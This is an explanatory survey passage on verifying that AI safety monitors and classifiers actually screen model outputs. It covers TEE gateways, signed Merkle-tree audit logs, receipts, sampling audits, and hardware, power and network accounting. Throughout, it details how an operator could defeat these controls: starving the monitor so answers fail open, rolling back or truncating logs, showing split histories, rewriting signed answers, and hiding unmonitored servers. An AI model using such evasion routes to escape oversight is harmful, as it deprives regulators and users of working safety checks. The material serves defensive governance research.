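At the end of a request, the runtime signs a close-out record that lists every attempt and its result, the provider's token counts, the expected charge, and hashes of the request, the policies and the answer. The customer's software recomputes the hashes and the charge from its own copies. It also checks the sequence of attempts and confirms that the signing key came from the attestation. In one test, Wang and Tian removed a failed first attempt from the record, and the software rejected the altered record.

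A company could add the classifier's hash, threshold and verdict to this record. The contract also suggests how the regulator could change the maximum blocking threshold by signing a new limit, without a new measurement.

The drawback is a larger program. Wang and Tian's runtime builds each provider's request itself instead of copying the customer's bytes. Xie and colleagues object that when a gateway rewrites content, its signature shows only that the gateway ran, so the auditor has to check the rewriting too. Published records can also leak information. Someone who suspects that a prompt was one of two candidates may be able to hash both and see which matches the record.

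The operator can still suppress a record. The customer then has genuine text but no confirmation that the answer is complete, so Wang and Tian advise applications to wait for the record before doing anything irreversible.

The prototype completed 30 live requests, each limited to a single provider, in a Nitro enclave. In a separate test on one Apple computer without an enclave, its peak throughput was 79% of an ordinary gateway's.

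### Limiting what the monitor may look for

A company could also use a gateway to spy on its customers. The same classifier can look for bioweapons or political opinions, depending on its instructions, which customers normally can't see. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) addresses this risk with a Plan, signed by both the company and the customer, that fixes what the monitor may look for. An open-source classifier in a TEE carries out the Plan, and changing its scope requires both signatures.

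*Auditor-in-a-Box*, an essay on the same protocol, applies it to business customers who don't want the company to keep readable copies of their conversations. If the company deletes everything, it can check only one message at a time and may miss a jailbreak spread over several. The protocol lets it keep encrypted logs instead:

1. The TEE creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key with its attestation.
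2. The company encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the encrypted copy.
3. Later, the company submits a query, such as whether any conversation that week sought help with a nerve agent.
4. The TEE checks the query against the Plan. If the query is within scope, the TEE decrypts the logs and runs the classifier.
5. A filter releases only the output that the Plan allows, which can be as little as one bit.

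In the essay's example, a language model does the scope check, so a cleverly worded query might get past it. Ordinary code can enforce the one-bit limit whatever the model does. But the limit applies to each run, so 1,000 runs could release 1,000 bits unless the Plan also caps the number of queries.

A customer who disputes a flag can submit a correction or a second query, and the TEE evaluates it using prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger records both failed and successful appeals, which exposes anyone who keeps trying small changes until the flag disappears.

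The protocol shows what the TEE did with the logs, but not what the company did elsewhere. The company handles conversations in plaintext while serving them, so it could keep a second copy. *Auditor-in-a-Box* acknowledges this gap and proposes that an auditor with access to the whole system return periodically. The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine, but anyone can sign in as either party, and no determined attacker has tested it.

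This kind of monitoring can't block an answer, because it examines conversations afterwards. It also gives the customer a veto over new searches, including searches for newly discovered attacks. A regulator that adopted it would need to set a minimum scope for every Plan.

### What a gateway can't tell from text

A gateway that handles only text can't run an activation probe or verify which model produced an answer. Wang and Tian say their proofs don't establish which model runs when a request names one. Not knowing the model matters less for a text classifier than for a probe, since instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous from any model. But it still matters if the company has promised to serve a particular approved model.

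A dishonest company's server could also encode an answer containing forbidden instructions as an innocent-looking recipe, and the company's app could decode it on the customer's device. The gateway would screen the recipe and correctly record that it had passed.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check that a server ran the model it claims to have run. The server supplies a fingerprint of the model's activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the claimed model over the same text and compares the results, which takes much less time than generating the answer did. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. But the checker needs the model's weights and enough hardware to run it, so a small gateway could only store the fingerprints for an auditor who has both.

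### When the monitor doesn't answer in time

The company decides how much processor time and memory the gateway gets, and a TEE can't force the company to provide more. The gateway's code must therefore specify what happens when the classifier returns no verdict.

A gateway that fails open releases the answer even if no verdict arrives. This keeps the service running when the classifier crashes, but it also gives the company an easy way to disable the monitor. If the gateway waits 500 milliseconds for a verdict and the company gives the classifier so little processor time that it always takes 600, every answer goes out unscreened. The attestation remains valid because the approved code is still running as written. An honest company could have the same problem, since Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds inside the enclave in Jin and colleagues' tests.

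A promise that covers every answer requires a gateway that fails closed, meaning it withholds each answer until it has a verdict. If the company starves the monitor, it also stops its own service, and customers will complain. But a crash, or an attacker who floods the classifier with requests, can also cut off honest customers. Frequent outages would give the company a stronger motive to build a path around the gateway.

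The regulator could allow a small number of unscreened answers, perhaps ten in a million, if the gateway marked each one and kept an encrypted copy for later screening. The gateway would then have to keep count, and the company could reset the counter by restarting it. AEGIS avoids this kind of attack by keeping no records between requests. A monitor with an allowance could instead request the allowance from the regulator's server, which would keep the count. Once the allowance ran out, the monitor would fail closed, blocking any answer it could not screen.

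## What can signed audit logs prove?

Months after an attack, a regulator may want to know what the monitor decided about one answer. By then the live connection has closed, and the evidence is a file on the company's disks. The monitor could write one record for each answer, containing the score, threshold, verdict and time, plus hashes of the prompt, answer and classifier. Cryptography can expose later changes to these records, but which changes it exposes depends on who holds the signing key and what the regulator has already saved.

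Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. But it doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a given claim, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out.

### From signatures to a Merkle tree

The simplest protection is for the monitor to sign each record. If the company later changes a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", the signature no longer matches. But the company can delete the whole record, and the remaining signatures will still be valid.

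A hash chain links the records in the same way that a TDX run-time register links start-up events, with each new hash covering the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

If the company alters, removes or moves record 500, h₅₀₀ changes, and so does every later hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on a chained log, 100 times each, and its checks caught every attempt, but the simulated attacker didn't have the secret key that protected the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, warns that someone who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the records from any point and recompute the chain. The regulator can detect this only if someone else has kept one of the original hashes.

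A chain is also slow to check. To connect the first of a million records to the latest hash, the regulator has to process all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. The standard version comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define two operations:

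leaf = H(0 ‖ record)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a node as a record. The log signs each tree head, which consists of the root hash and the number of records.

Suppose a log has four records with leaf hashes a, b, c and d. To show that the third record is in the log, the company sends the regulator an inclusion proof, which consists of d and the node above a and b. The regulator hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with the other node, and compares the outcome with the root. Each additional hash doubles the number of records a proof can handle. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of one million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes, and a proof for a log of one billion needs 30 hashes.

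A consistency proof shows that the company has only added records. Suppose the regulator saved the root k when the log had four records, and the log now has seven. The old tree forms the left half of the new one, so the company sends l, the node above the three new records. If H(1 ‖ k ‖ l) equals the new root, the first four records are unchanged. Other sizes need more hashes, but never more than 21 (672 bytes) for a million records.

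| Protection | What the regulator can detect | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on each record | An altered record | Delete or reorder records |
| Signatures and a hash chain | Also a record deleted from the middle or moved | Cut records off the end, or rewrite the log if it has the key |
| A Merkle tree whose head the regulator has saved | Any change to the records under that head | Cut off newer records, or show someone else a different log |

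These protections add little overhead and cost little money. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) chains the records of an AI agent's actions, groups them into Merkle trees and publishes the roots on a public blockchain. Recording an action added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Publishing a root for every 100 actions cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions, or 0.23 cents per root. At this price, a company that published one root a minute would pay about $3.30 a day, however many answers it served.

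The log doesn't have to contain customers' conversations. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details in the log and encrypt the contents separately, with a different key for each record. The company can then disclose some conversations without exposing the rest. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, erases old contents but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain can still be verified.

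### Who holds the signing key?

A company that has the signing key can invent a month of records overnight, with plausible times and scores, and every signature and hash will be correct. If the regulator has saved the log's tree heads, the company can only invent records that those heads don't yet cover.

One remedy is to generate the signing key inside the monitor's TEE and have the hardware attest the key, as KNOX does for its execution graph. Only the measured program can then sign records. The auditor still has to confirm that the program never exports the key and never signs records that the company supplies.

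Another remedy is to change the key after each record:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The monitor deletes each key Kᵢ as soon as it has computed the next key, Kᵢ₊₁. Someone who steals K₉₀₀ can compute later keys but can't reverse the hash to recover K₈₉₉, so they can't forge replacements for older records. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, credits Schneier and Kelsey with applying this idea to logs on untrusted machines.

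Key evolution was designed for a machine that is uncompromised at first and that an attacker later takes over. A company that is dishonest from the beginning can keep a copy of the first key, K₀, and derive every later key from it. The method therefore helps the regulator only if a TEE creates K₀ and deletes the old keys. If someone later breaks into the TEE, key evolution limits the damage, but records written after the break-in are worthless as evidence, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept for their system.

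The formula above uses secret keys, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. If the company and the regulator both held K₀, neither could prove to a court which of them had written a disputed record. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the regulator can verify a signature without being able to produce one.

An outside auditor could also hold the key and sign each tree head as it arrives, so the company couldn't backdate a record. But the auditor would see only a hash and couldn't tell whether the records beneath it were true. Signing every record this way would make the service depend on the auditor's servers, so one signature a minute is more practical. If a TEE key signed the records and the auditor signed the tree heads, a dishonest company would have to defeat both protections.

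### Missing endings and conflicting histories

Even with the key in a TEE, the company controls the disk that stores the log and decides when the monitor restarts. It can exploit this in several ways.

The company can cut records off the end of the log. As *BioFirewall* explains, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log cut from 1,000 records to 900 looks like a log that never had more than 900. To detect the cut, the regulator needs the latest hash and the record count from another source. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) puts both in a signed checkpoint, but the company can still remove anything written after the latest checkpoint. If the monitor sends the regulator a checkpoint every minute and logs 100 answers a second, the company can remove up to 6,000 records at any time.

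The company can also roll back the monitor by restoring an old copy of its state. A TEE loses its memory when it restarts, so the monitor saves its latest hash and record count in an encrypted file on the company's disk. The company can't read or alter the file, but it can copy it. Suppose it copies the file at record 900, lets the monitor write 100 more records and then restarts the monitor with the old copy. The monitor continues from record 901 and signs a second version of the later records with its genuine key. The company then has two valid endings to the log and can keep whichever it prefers.

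A monotonic counter, a number that software can raise but never lower, prevents this. The monitor raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new value in the file. After a restart, it continues only if the file and the counter match. The counter must be out of the company's reach, because whoever runs the host can reset a counter that the host's software provides. The regulator's server could keep it, as it could for the allowance of unscreened answers.

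Finally, the company can show different logs to different people. It might give the regulator a log in which the monitor blocked a dangerous answer, and give the customer one in which the monitor approved it. Each log can pass its own consistency checks. "Certificate Transparency" (Laurie et al.) notes that a dishonest log can do this, but leaves the remedy outside its specification.

Customers and the regulator can detect such a split by comparing tree heads. An outside witness automates this comparison by signing a new head only after checking a proof that the new log extends the one it signed before. If everyone rejects heads without the witness's signature, the company can't maintain two logs unless the witness helps. Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses lets the service continue when one is offline. Any two such pairs share at least one witness, so a split would still require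 a witness to sign both versions.

Publishing every head publicly has a similar effect. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of fixing a log's history and conclude that a public blockchain is most useful to parties who haven't already agreed on whom to trust. For parties who have, a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The company and its regulator can agree on a witness in the licence, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

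Signed tree heads do not preserve the records themselves. The company could publish valid tree heads for a year and then report that a storage failure destroyed the conversations. The regulator would need a copy held elsewhere, or a rule that treats a missing record as a violation.

### Receipts for individual answers

Customers can also hold part of the evidence. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt to the responses of existing model APIs. The signer, called the issuer, commits to a hash of the customer's request and a hash of the answer. As with Proof-of-Guardrail, the customer checks both against their own copies.

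Software between the customer and the model often adds harmless fields to a request, such as a tracking number. AEX therefore lets the customer choose which fields the hash covers. AEX can also commit to the absence of a field, so nobody can insert one the customer left out without being detected.

For an answer that arrives in pieces, AEX builds a hash chain that starts from the request. If r is the hash of the original request, e is the hash of the request after any approved rewriting, and Hᵢ is the hash of piece i and its position, then, leaving out some fixed labels:

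c₀ = H(r ‖ e)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The issuer signs the last value. Verification fails if anyone inserts, removes or reorders a piece, or cuts the answer short. Signed checkpoints let the customer confirm the first part of an answer even if the connection breaks.

AEX also covers gateways that change an answer, for example by removing a passage that a monitor flagged. The model's provider signs a hash of the original answer, and the gateway signs a receipt that links this hash to the new answer's hash. The customer can confirm, without seeing the removed text, that an approved gateway made the change. But they can't tell whether the change was correct, and they must wait for the complete answer before checking the receipt, because AEX doesn't allow checkpoints on a stream that a gateway has altered.

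Verifying a response takes little time. In 100 test runs, the median ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Guan ran all the tests on one computer with a simulated provider, so the figures don't show how AEX would perform in a large service.

AEX is designed to catch tampering between the issuer and the customer. If the issuer is dishonest, the receipt shows only that the issuer signed it. The AI company would be the natural issuer, so the regulator should instead require the attested monitor to sign receipts, which Guan's design allows. The monitor would also have to add its verdict to each receipt, because an ordinary AEX receipt doesn't show that a classifier ran.

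Receipts are more useful when there is also a log. In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to produce the proof is evidence against the log. A customer with a receipt could likewise demand proof that an answer was logged, which would expose the company if it had deleted the record. This depends on customers keeping their receipts and complaining, so it won't expose the deletion of answers that customers were glad to get.

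### Checking a sample

The regulator can't recheck every answer, but it can check a random sample. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use sampling to find out whether a company is serving the model it advertises:

1. The company publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. For each answer, it stores the logits, the scores from which the model chooses each token, and sends the customer a hash of them.
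3. An auditor poses as a customer, receives an answer and only then asks for a proof.
4. The company runs the full-precision model on the same request inside a TEE, forces it to choose the same tokens, and reports how far the stored logits are from the new ones.

The comparison uses distances because GPUs don't give exactly the same numbers each time. With an unmodified Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. The share rose to 1.7% when the researchers compressed the model's numbers to eight bits, and to 11% when they substituted a smaller model.

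Storing and hashing the logits reduced throughput by 1% or less and used about a kilobyte of storage per token. The company can delete this data if no audit request arrives within a set period. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, because the prototype runs it on an ordinary processor with Intel TDX. The GPUs that serve customers need no trusted hardware.

A single audit may miss a violation. At thresholds chosen to make false alarms extremely rare, audits caught 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from compressed models and at least 42% of answers from substituted models. Guo and colleagues therefore rely on many audits. If a company cheats on 10% of answers and an audit of one of those answers has a 1% chance of detecting the cheating, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection.

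These figures assume that the company cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor's queries. A company that switches off its monitor for one favoured customer would probably escape detection. Also, IMMACULATE checks the model, not the monitor. The regulator could adapt it by having the company log the classifier's scores and rerun the approved classifier on a sample of requests.

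The chance of missing a problem is easy to calculate if each check is reliable. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the regulator checks k of them at random. One check misses with probability 1 − f, so all k miss with probability:

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, the probability that 300 random checks find none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records that are false, and hardly at all on the length of the log.

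| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a check detects only half of the false records, f in the formula halves and the regulator needs about twice as many checks. The checks must also be independent, because 300 records from one server reveal little about the other 999.

Before it can rely on this calculation, the regulator must hold:

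- a tree head that the company committed to before it learned which records the regulator would choose;
- random numbers that the company could neither predict nor influence;
- the prompt, the answer and an inclusion proof for each chosen record, with any refusal counted as a false record;
- a way to recognise a false record, such as the approved classifier and evidence of what the customer received.

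The formula also covers only records in the log. If 1% of answers never reach the logger, a sample of the log can't reveal them.

### A genuine record of a false input

Logs help the regulator discover misconduct after it happens. Laurie and colleagues make the same point about Certificate Transparency, which lets others find a bad certificate but doesn't stop anyone from issuing one. A record with a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and a verdict of "released" would be strong evidence against the company, although the customer would already have the instructions.

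Suppose the serving software gives the monitor a soup recipe but sends the customer instructions for making a nerve agent. The monitor scores the recipe at 0.02 and signs a truthful record of what it received. The record enters the Merkle tree, and the witnesses sign the tree head. Years later, the inclusion proof still works, and rerunning the classifier on the logged text still gives 0.02, because the log has accurately preserved a false input. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the more general point that monitoring records are only as trustworthy as the environment that produces them.

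In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on software that runs AI agents and records their actions. They modified one such program to write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The program's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

Careful reading didn't reliably detect alterations either. When the researchers altered single items in other records, a human panel noticed 37% of the changes. The best language model detected about half, excluding a model that also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered.

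Comparing the agent software's records with a separate log of its traffic with the model, recorded outside that software, worked much better. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. It also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left refused replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted.

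A regulator could check the monitor's log against a separate record from the customer's device or from a cloud host that rents machines to the company. A second log that the company also controls would add little, because the company could write the same false answer in both. The customer's copy of the answer is harder for the company to falsify. If its hash differs from the one in the monitor's log, the regulator knows that the monitor evaluated a different text from the one the customer received.

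Under Zhao's rules for testing claims, one authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim that the monitor screened every answer. To support the claim, the regulator would need evidence that the records include every answer and that each record is correct. If either kind of evidence is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, even if every signature in the log is valid.

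## What stops the operator from serving the model without the monitor?

Even if all 1,000 servers run the approved monitor, sign every answer and keep perfect logs, the company can copy the model to ten other servers that have no monitor and send some customers there. Evidence from the original servers would not reveal this, so besides checking that the monitor is intact, the regulator has to check separately that no copy of the model is being served without it.

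*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) lists a "shadow model" among six ways a firm could hide changes to its model, and proposes TEE attestation as the countermeasure. Attestation alone covers only the machines that the firm presents. To cover other machines, a regulator can try to lock the weights to servers that run the monitor, have customers' software reject unmonitored answers, or account for all the hardware that could run the model.

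### Changing an answer after the monitor signs it

The company can also get round the monitor without a second copy of the model. After the monitor screens and signs an answer inside the TEE, the answer crosses other software that the company controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a common layout in which a front-end gateway ends the customer's encrypted connection, and traffic behind it travels as plaintext. That gateway could replace a signed refusal with forbidden instructions and encrypt them for the customer, while the monitor's log would still show a refusal.

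The customer's software can guard against this by requiring a connection that ends inside the TEE, or by checking the answer against the signed hash.

Both protections depend on who wrote the customer's software. An app from the company could verify the signed answer, discard it and display a different one. A web page has the same weakness, because the company's server sends the checking code each time the customer opens the page.

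### Locking the weights to the monitor

A server can't run a model without its weights. The model's developer can therefore encrypt them and release the key only to a program that contains the monitor. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system of this kind for a developer that licenses a model to a customer:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
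2. It gives the key, with a policy for releasing it, to a key broker that runs in a confidential virtual machine.
3. The customer's serving program sends the broker an attestation.
4. If the attestation matches the policy, the broker sends the key.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts serving.

A customer who removes the monitor has only an encrypted file. In this system, changing even a start-up argument prevents the program from getting the decryption key. Gloria Z adds that a server also shouldn't accept users' data until the attestation has passed.

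The policy has to identify the right program. Confidential AI uses a version of Kubernetes, software that distributes packaged programs called containers across many machines. The hardware measures each machine's image at launch, but the containers start later. Two containers on one machine therefore produce the same attestation, so a container without a monitor could request the key meant for one with a monitor. To prevent this, Confidential AI had to give each workload its own identity. It couldn't take that identity from Kubernetes' control software, because a dishonest host could alter it.

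The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early prototype, built with the start-up Mithril Security, that let a developer keep some control over a model leased to an untrusted borrower. The model ran in an Intel SGX enclave, which reported usage and included an off-switch. The institute warned that the prototype wasn't ready for use because it ran on ordinary CPUs and some hardware attacks still had to be addressed.

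A key broker can provide a weaker off-switch by withholding the key, which stops servers from restarting. Servers already running keep the decrypted weights until someone shuts them down, unless the approved program erases them when the broker does not renew its permission.

All these arrangements protect a developer from a host. In the regulator's case, the developer is the suspect, and it could have kept a copy of the weights before encrypting them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. At 100 gigabits per second, the developer could copy them in 80 seconds. Barnett argues that it may be infeasible to verify that an owner has deleted every copy, even when it has. He also notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run, so a hidden service could be small.

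A developer with a plaintext copy of the weights doesn't need the key, so giving the regulator control of the key broker wouldn't stop it from serving the model without the monitor. Preventing that would require the weights, including every saved checkpoint and later fine-tuned version, to exist only inside attested machines from the start of training. Confidential AI's process begins only when the developer encrypts a finished model.

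The method is more useful when a company licenses its model to other firms. The regulator could require the company to give these firms only encrypted weights and to release the key only to programs that include the monitor. The firms then couldn't serve the model without the monitor unless they broke the hardware or obtained a leaked copy.

### Having customers refuse unmonitored answers

Suppose a bank uses the company's model to prepare payments and wants an action monitor to check each one. The bank's software verifies the server's attestation before sending a prompt and accepts only answers that the monitor has signed, so the ten hidden servers can't serve the bank. The bank doesn't have to find them or know how many exist, because its own checks cover all its traffic.

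Customers who want forbidden answers won't make this check, and the company could give them the address of an unmonitored server. When the company uses the model itself, no outside customer is there to check. Such internal use could matter a great deal. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running.

The regulator can open ordinary accounts and test whether their answers carry valid evidence. As with samples of a log, a few hundred tests would probably expose a company that left the monitor off for a random 1% of requests. But a dishonest company would send requests from suspected test accounts to monitored servers. Gloria Z recommends designs that make it hard for an operator to single out a user, such as relays that hide who sent a request. Relays could keep the company from recognizing the regulator's tests, but a customer who colludes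 with the company can still identify themselves by putting a password in the prompt.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes future hardware that could issue receipts showing that a deployed model was under automated oversight. A cooperative customer could demand a receipt with each answer. Customers who wanted unmonitored answers would have no reason to do so, so the regulator would need receipts for everything the chips did to find those answers.

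### Accounting for the hardware

Compute accounting compares the work a company declares with the most its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to use this method to rule out a secret training run. An auditor verifies the declared jobs, partly by rerunning some of them, and adds up the computing they used. If the chips had too little capacity left for a prohibited run, the company can't have done one on them.

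Even an honestly declared total may differ from the number of operations the chips performed. In the paper's example, a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeat some steps to save memory. An auditor who counted only the declared operations could not account for a third of the chips' work.

The auditor also has to know which chips exist. Barnett considers new production relatively easy to track, because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Chips already sold are harder to track, especially smuggled chips and those in military data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden clusters through inspections, suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and public sources such as news reports. These methods are better at finding large buildings than a few servers in an ordinary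 office.

### What could 1% of the hardware do?

Gloria Z's June 2026 essay shows how much a small gap in the accounts could matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and hides 1% of that capacity:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of about 100 days for the hidden chips to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold for training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The calculation therefore concerns undeclared training and assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

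Unmonitored serving needs a different calculation. In the running example, 1% of the fleet is ten servers. Assume that:

- each server has eight GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second;
- the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations;
- the GPUs reach 10% of their full speed, because memory limits how fast they can generate text;
- a prompt and its answer together contain 1,000 tokens.

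One server can then handle:

(8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000) = 4 answers a second

Ten servers could produce 40 answers a second, or about 3.5 million a day. A model half the size would roughly double that figure, and longer conversations would reduce it.

A secret training run needs a lot of computing before it crosses a threshold, but a single unmonitored answer can be harmful. Someone who needed 100 answers to plan an attack would occupy one server for 25 seconds, or about 0.00003% of the fleet's daily capacity. Compute accounting might reveal a large unmonitored service, but it could not realistically detect an operator serving one customer without the monitor.

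### Measuring power

An outsider can measure power without trusting the company's software, but the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an NVIDIA A100, depending mainly on the number format but also on the values being multiplied. A company could choose values that take less energy to multiply for its declared work and use the saved energy for hidden work, while the metered total remained plausible.

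In their main case, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit work costs at least 0.51 and can run twice as fast. If the declared work fills a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the hidden work, as a fraction of that same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of these two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

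The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the machine draws without doing any declared work. The limits meet at about 1.16 when h is 0.42. So in the worst case, the number of hidden operations that the meter can't rule out is larger than the number the whole machine could perform in the declared format.

This is an upper bound, and the company might not be able to achieve all the favourable conditions at once, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case. In the company's fleet, that would still leave room for the equivalent of 59 hidden servers. The experiments used the GPU's own energy counter in a laboratory, so they don't show how well an external meter would work across a data centre.

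Power measurements can also miss unmonitored serving, because the test by Kimpson and colleagues raises an alarm only when a machine uses too much energy, and switching off a monitor saves energy. In the running example, screening takes the equivalent of about 190 servers. A company that stopped screening could run ten hidden servers and still use less energy than it declared.

Other power measurements are meant to identify the type of work a GPU is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the current during its declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. A detector trained only on these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing hidden training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared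 text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector depends on honest recordings. It sets its alarm threshold from a group of 340 five-second windows. Kimpson found that when 18 windows of training were added to that group, the detector missed every hidden run of one kind, and it raised no alarms on declared work that would have revealed the problem. He recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and then test the detector with hidden work that closely resembles the declared work.

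Kimpson tested for hidden training, not hidden serving. An unmonitored server reads prompts and generates text just as a monitored one does, so its electrical current would probably look like declared work. The regulator could test this by switching off the classifier on a test server and checking whether the detector raised an alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for undeclared training in a whole facility's power use by searching for a regular pulse that is absent from its model of inference. A second, unmonitored copy of the model would add inference but not this pulse.

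### Testing memory and rerunning work

A regulator can also test what a GPU holds in its memory. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) required an H100 to keep a 60-gigabyte block of data in its memory and hash it at unpredictable times. The reply took over 350 milliseconds longer if another program had pushed the data out to the server's main memory. A 72-billion-parameter language model pushed part of the block out and visibly slowed the reply.

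This test could help confirm that a supposedly idle GPU isn't running a large model. It is harder to use on a GPU that is serving customers, because the block takes up most of the memory the model needs. Gloria Z suggests testing instead whether the approved weights are in memory. That could reveal a substituted model, but a server running the approved model without the monitor would hold the same weights and pass. Monfared and colleagues didn't measure error rates, and they say their tests don't prove correct execution.

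A company could also cheat by overstating how much computing its declared work needed and using the difference for hidden work. Gloria Z proposes rerunning randomly chosen jobs in confidential virtual machines to check the claimed amounts. But the auditor can rerun only jobs the company has declared.

### Recording everything that leaves

Network measurements suit serving better, because an unmonitored answer has to leave the data centre to reach a customer. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit between the servers and the outside world, hash all traffic in both directions and send the hashes to the verifier. The company would store the original data. The verifier could later choose some hashes at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier.

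Passive optical splitters would let both sides watch the hashes leave the device. The company could confirm that no customer data went with them, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the company's processors. The device would also rewrite some packet headers and change the timing of packets, because the company could use either to smuggle out information.

Random checks would probably expose a large unmonitored service, but if only 100 answers went unmonitored, the regulator would have to check about 3% of all answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The regulator might do better to have the facility reassemble every outgoing answer and match it with a signed record from the monitor, since comparing hashes takes little computing.

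The device could also expose an answer that the front-end gateway changed. The gateway sits outside the device in the proposed layout, so it could still replace a signed answer after the device had hashed it. But if a server in the same data centre wrote the replacement, it must have crossed the device too. The device would also record the answers that the company's staff received in offices elsewhere.

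The design by Cankaya and colleagues wouldn't record an AI agent that worked entirely inside the data centre. They say it prevents the results of hidden work from leaving but doesn't directly prevent the work. It also assumes that someone guards the building against other connections, and it leaves undeclared hardware out of scope. The design is a specification, and nobody has yet tested it in a working data centre.

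None of these measurements removes the need for inspections. Nagaraj reaches a similar conclusion about models that keep learning while in service. He proves that limited-precision monitoring data will always leave some small changes undetected, and recommends periodic, intrusive audits in addition to monitoring.

### Where an outsider can confirm coverage

| Situation | Can an outsider confirm coverage today? | What it depends on |
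|---|---|---|
| A customer's own software checks every answer | Yes, for that customer | The customer doesn't rely on the company's app to make the check |
| A host has only ever received encrypted weights | Yes, for that host | The developer protects the key and its own copies |
| A cloud host blocks every exit except the attested gateway | Only for the machines it rents to the company | The host is honest |
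| A company has plaintext weights and its own data centre | No | It would need devices like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed, and inspections |
| A customer colludes with the company, or the company uses the model itself | No | The people receiving the answers have no reason to report them |
| The company has hardware that nobody else knows about | No | Inspectors would first have to find it |

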